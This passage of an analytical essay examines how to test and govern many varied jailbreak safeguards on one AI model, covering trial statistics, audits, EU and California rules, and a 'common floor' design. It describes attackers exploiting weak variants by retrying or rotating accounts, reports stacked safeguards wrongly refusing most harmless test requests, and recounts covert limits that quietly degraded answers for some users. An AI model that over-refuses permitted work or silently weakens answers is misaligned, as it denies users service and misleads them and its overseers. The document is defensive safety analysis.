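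trials without a failure. Testing 100 variants separately takes 300,000. If the developer wants 95% confidence that all 100 variants meet the limit, and not just 95% for each one, every variant needs about 7,600 clean trials, or 760,000 in total.

Good variants can fail this test by chance. A variant that lets through 0.01% of requests, a tenth of the allowed rate, still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 trials and would then need a longer test.

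### When can variants share evidence?

If the developer draws a variant at random for each request, 3,000 trials without a failure show that the average failure rate across variants is below 0.1%. One variant can still be much weaker than the rest. If 99 variants never fail and the last fails 10% of the time, the average is 0.1%. If each account is instead assigned one variant, an attacker whose account has the weak one would get through once in ten tries on average.

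Test results from one variant apply better to another when the two share a component that works the same way in both. Three of the safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested judge a prompt without using the model, and they blocked the same share of attack prompts on Vicuna as on Llama-2. The middle-layer probe, which reads the model's activations, blocked none of the fluent attack prompts on Vicuna but 49% on Llama-2, so a developer who changes the model has to test its probes again.

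The order of the safeguards also matters because some of them change what the next one receives. Alotaibi and Ahmed warn that putting the same seven safeguards in another order creates a different system. Seven safeguards can be arranged in 5,040 orders, so a developer who made variants by shuffling them would need about 15 million clean trials to test every order separately.

The figure of 3,000 also assumes independent trials, and test prompts are rarely independent. A tester might try 100 kinds of harmful behavior 30 times each. If two tries at the same behavior have a correlation of ρ, n trials with m tries per behavior are worth roughly

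n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's repeated attacks on unprotected Vicuna, ρ was about 0.62. With that value, 3,000 trials are worth only about 160, enough to show a failure rate below 1.9%.

Adaptive attackers are a more basic problem because they don't choose requests at random. If one prompt in a million gets past a safeguard, 3,000 random trials will miss it 99.7% of the time, but an attacker can search for it. The guard classifier in the same study let through 3% under one attack method and 19% under another, so a confidence level applies only to the kind of attack the developer sampled.

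Developers therefore also report how long skilled people searched for a jailbreak without finding one. Anthropic reported 1,000 hours of testing for Fable 5. Repeating that on each of 100 variants would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work for one person. Testers could save time by assuming that a result for one variant holds for the rest. That assumption is safer when the variants behave alike under attack, but such variants also do less to stop a jailbreak from spreading.

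### What do a system card, a government test and an audit certify?

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, and they share one system card. Readers can keep track of two versions. For 100 variants, a card could summarize the results by reporting the average, the worst or a single example. Of these, only the worst result would show every user the minimum protection to expect.

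*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign the code have to tell the EU's AI Office which versions of a model they offer and how the safeguards differ. If a deliberate change undermines their case that the risks are acceptable, they have to do a full new risk assessment before releasing the change. They also have to update the report on their most capable models at least every six months unless, for example, nothing relevant about the model has changed. Each update needs a version number and a log of what changed and why.

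The code's appendices, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, require tests to be reproducible and to measure how well safeguards withstand attack. They give at least 20 business days as an appropriate length for most evaluations. A developer who introduced a new variant every week and spent 20 business days evaluating each one would always have four evaluations running.

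The code can reduce this work by letting developers skip outside evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. A model qualifies only if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, it scores no higher on capability tests, and no known difference between the two models, including in their safeguards, is likely to raise the risk materially. Variants built around a single model would easily meet the capability condition, but the developer would still need evidence about their safeguards. If the original model later stops counting as safe, the developer has six months to find another reference model or complete the assessments it skipped.

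California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires developers to publish a report before releasing a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers explain in their own published frameworks how they decide which changes are substantial, so they have some freedom to treat small differences between variants as too minor for a new report. They can redact details to protect their cybersecurity, but must keep the full text for five years. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, which might rule out publishing only the strongest variant's results.

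Government tests may not cover the safeguards. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, evaluate their models before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). But developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. These tests measure what a model can do if its safeguards fail. The results apply to every variant, because the underlying model is the same, but they don't show how well any safeguard works.

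According to Anthropic, CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards, both the original version and the one with the retrained classifier, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic has promised to share the safeguards it builds in response to significant jailbreaks so that the government can test them independently. With 100 variants of the safeguards, government testers would have to choose which ones to examine.

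An auditor who samples variants can easily miss the weak ones. If five of 100 variants are weak and the auditor tests ten at random, there is a 58% chance of missing all five. The auditor would have to test 45 to have a 95% chance of including at least one weak variant. A small sample can therefore support a claim about most users' safeguards, but it provides little evidence about the weakest safeguard in use.

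### Unequal refusals

Testing safeguards separately doesn't show how many harmless requests they will block together. Alotaibi and Ahmed sent Vicuna 100 harmless requests written as counterparts to harmful ones, and 400 from OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusals. They counted a request as refused if either a safeguard blocked it or the model declined it. The attack figures in the table are for the attack that recombined stock sentences.

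| Safeguards on Vicuna | Counterpart requests refused | OR-Bench requests refused | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 16% | 74% |
| Guard classifier | 26% | 35% | 3% |
| System prompt that encourages refusal | 39% | 86% | 75% |
| All seven, predicted from separate tests | 60% | 90% | 1.7% |
| All seven, measured together | 83% | 99.5% | 2.3% |

The full stack refused 23 counterpart requests that no safeguard refused alone. Two of the seven safeguards change what the model generates, one by adding instructions and the other by voting over altered copies of the prompt, and together they caused refusals that neither caused separately. Without the guard classifier, the other six still refused 82% of the counterpart requests, so they caused most of the false refusals, while the guard did most of the blocking in this attack. Both sets of requests resemble harmful ones, so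 people with ordinary questions would see far fewer refusals.

A system without deliberate variation can still give different responses to the same prompt. Alotaibi and Ahmed used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, so the same prompt should always get the same response. When they reran 700 prompts, 6.3% of the responses changed. If two tokens are almost equally likely, tiny rounding differences can change which one the model picks, and these differences depend on which other prompts the computer is processing at the same time.

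Small differences in refusal rates become large ones in software that calls a model many times. Suppose a program makes ten calls per run, and one safeguard variant wrongly refuses 0.5% of calls while another wrongly refuses 2%. A developer testing on an account with the milder variant will see about 5% of runs interrupted, but a customer with the stricter variant will see about 18%, and the developer may be unable to find the cause.

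Bug reports are already hard to reproduce with a single set of safeguards. According to Anthropic's support page, its checks review all of the model's input, including stored memory, files and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. With several variants, support staff would also need to know which one handled the request. A developer could attach an encrypted identifier to each response, much as Abrath and colleagues had diversified programs send their seeds with crash reports. Staff could then rerun the right variant, and attackers would not learn which one they had faced.

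Using several variants makes jailbreak reports harder to check. If a jailbreak works on only one of eight variants, an employee who tests it on a randomly assigned account has a one in eight chance of reproducing it and may reject a correct report. If the developer also rotates variants, a researcher who finds that a reported jailbreak has stopped working can't tell whether the developer fixed the flaw or switched to another variant. The EU code normally lets developers delay outside evaluators' publications by up to 30 business days, and by then a developer who rotates monthly may have retired the affected variant.

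Users with the same job can also get different service for the same price. Suppose half of all accounts have a variant that wrongly refuses 1% of a security engineer's requests, and the other half have one that wrongly refuses 9%. At 100 requests a week, an engineer with the first variant loses about one answer a week, and an engineer with the second loses about nine. Choosing a variant at random for each request would give both an average of five wrong refusals, but then anyone, including an attacker, could often get past a refusal by asking again.

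Reassigning accounts every month would even out the refusals over a year. It would also let an attacker with a single account try twelve variants. If each variant has an independent 5% chance of being weak, the attacker's chance of getting at least one weak variant rises from 5% to 46%.

### Secret variation and outside scrutiny

The best argument for secrecy is that attackers do better when they know what they are attacking. Earlier researchers had built attacks only on undefended image classifiers, and Fenaux and colleagues found that this could lead them to underestimate the damage to defended classifiers by up to a factor of 3.73. An attacker who knows how a defender makes its variants can build similar variants to practice on.

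The best argument for scrutiny is that outsiders can't hold a developer to its claims if they don't know which system they are using. A developer could put weak safeguards on some accounts, or use safety as an excuse to give competitors worse service, and nobody outside the company could show that it had done so.

Fable 5's hidden limits on AI development gave researchers a concrete reason to worry about this. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes a system card excerpt in which Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. These figures describe a very uneven burden. If the affected organizations sent an average number of requests, the limits would have weakened about 30% or more of their answers. They probably sent more than average, which would make the share lower.

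People whom the limits might never have affected also objected. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling the covert loss of access "appalling". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. Even people who usually side with Anthropic on safety criticized the policy. Earlier in 2026, developers had complained that unannounced changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, made it perform worse.

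Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Anthropic defended the restrictions partly on national security grounds and partly because its terms of service forbid customers to build competing AI systems. Outsiders could not easily separate these motives. Researchers also worried that hidden limits could distort evaluations, according to WinBuzzer (2026). Tests of Fable 5's ability to do AI research during those first days might have understated what the model could do without the limits.

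Secrecy and scrutiny conflict less than this dispute suggests. To keep attackers guessing, a developer has to hide which variant handles a request and how each one works, but it can still reveal that variants exist, what they should block and how widely their results differ. Anthropic already publishes a detailed list of the cyber tasks that Fable 5's classifiers should and should not block, without publishing the classifiers. If every variant is meant to follow the same list, users get different results only when a variant makes an error.

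Under the EU code, the AI Office generally receives unredacted reports, while the public may get only a summary. This gives attackers little help, but it works only if the AI Office has enough staff to read about every variant. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit.

### Computing and maintenance

The computation that safeguards need varies widely with their design. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack, the guard classifier had eight billion parameters, while the model it protected had seven billion. The voting safeguard had the model answer four altered copies of each prompt, which takes about four times the computation of a single answer. Anthropic's two-stage system of a probe and a classifier adds about 1% to the computation.

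Under per-account assignment or per-query randomization, only one variant has to run for each request, so using 100 variants need not take more computing per answer than using one. Creating the variants can take much more computing, however. The initial training of even a small model takes 15,000 chip-hours, so training 100 variants separately would take 1.5 million. Retraining only the safety behavior takes much less computing, but Chang and colleagues found that it does little to change which jailbreaks work.

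Safeguards also need people to maintain them. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. It later began setting up a round-the-clock team to watch the main channels for reporting jailbreaks. After the June report, it had one classifier to retrain. With 100 classifiers, staff would have to check a new jailbreak against all of them, repair those it got past, and make sure each repair did not cause too many new false refusals.

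### A common floor

A developer can avoid much of this testing by putting one thoroughly tested safeguard, a common floor, under every variant. Every request and answer has to pass the floor, and the varied layers can only block more. Any attack that gets past a complete variant must then also get past the floor, so

failure rate of any variant ≤ failure rate of the floor.

If the floor's failure rate is below 0.1% in 3,000 trials, the same limit holds for all 100 variants against that kind of attack, with no need for another 297,000 trials. A weak variant is also less dangerous, since an attacker who finds one still has to get past the floor. The 92% chance that at least one of 50 variants is weak would then no longer make the system easier to break than one with a single safeguard for everyone.

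This guarantee fails if a varied layer can overrule the floor or change its input. A layer can overrule the floor when the system averages their scores. A layer that rewrites prompts can lead the model to give answers the developer never tested the floor on. The varied layers should therefore only allow or block, and the floor should check the final answer.

Each added layer can increase false refusals but never reduce them, so a floor doesn't limit them. The developer can run all variants on the same harmless requests and reject any variant that refuses too many. Measuring a refusal rate of about 1% to within 0.2 percentage points takes around 9,500 requests per variant. Testing for false refusals is easier than testing against attackers, because the developer can sample harmless requests at random from normal use instead of having to search for them.

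Falling back to a weaker model also reduces the harm from unequal refusals. When Fable 5's biology classifier blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to Opus 5, which has less biological capability. With varied safeguards, a user on a strict variant would get a weaker answer more often, but would seldom get no answer. Users could see the same fallback notice whichever layer caused it, so that honest users know what happened and attackers learn little about their variant.

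Auditors and registered researchers could have test accounts that let them choose the variant, so that they can repeat an experiment. Before releasing a variant, the developer could publish its cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that reveals nothing about how the variant works. An auditor who later received the variant could check it against the fingerprint to confirm that the developer had not substituted a stronger variant for the test.

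A small number of variants also gives most of the benefit. If a jailbreak beats only one variant, going from one variant to four cuts its reach from 100% of accounts to 25%, and testing the three extra variants separately takes 9,000 clean trials. Going from four to 100 cuts the reach by another 24 percentage points and takes another 288,000 trials.
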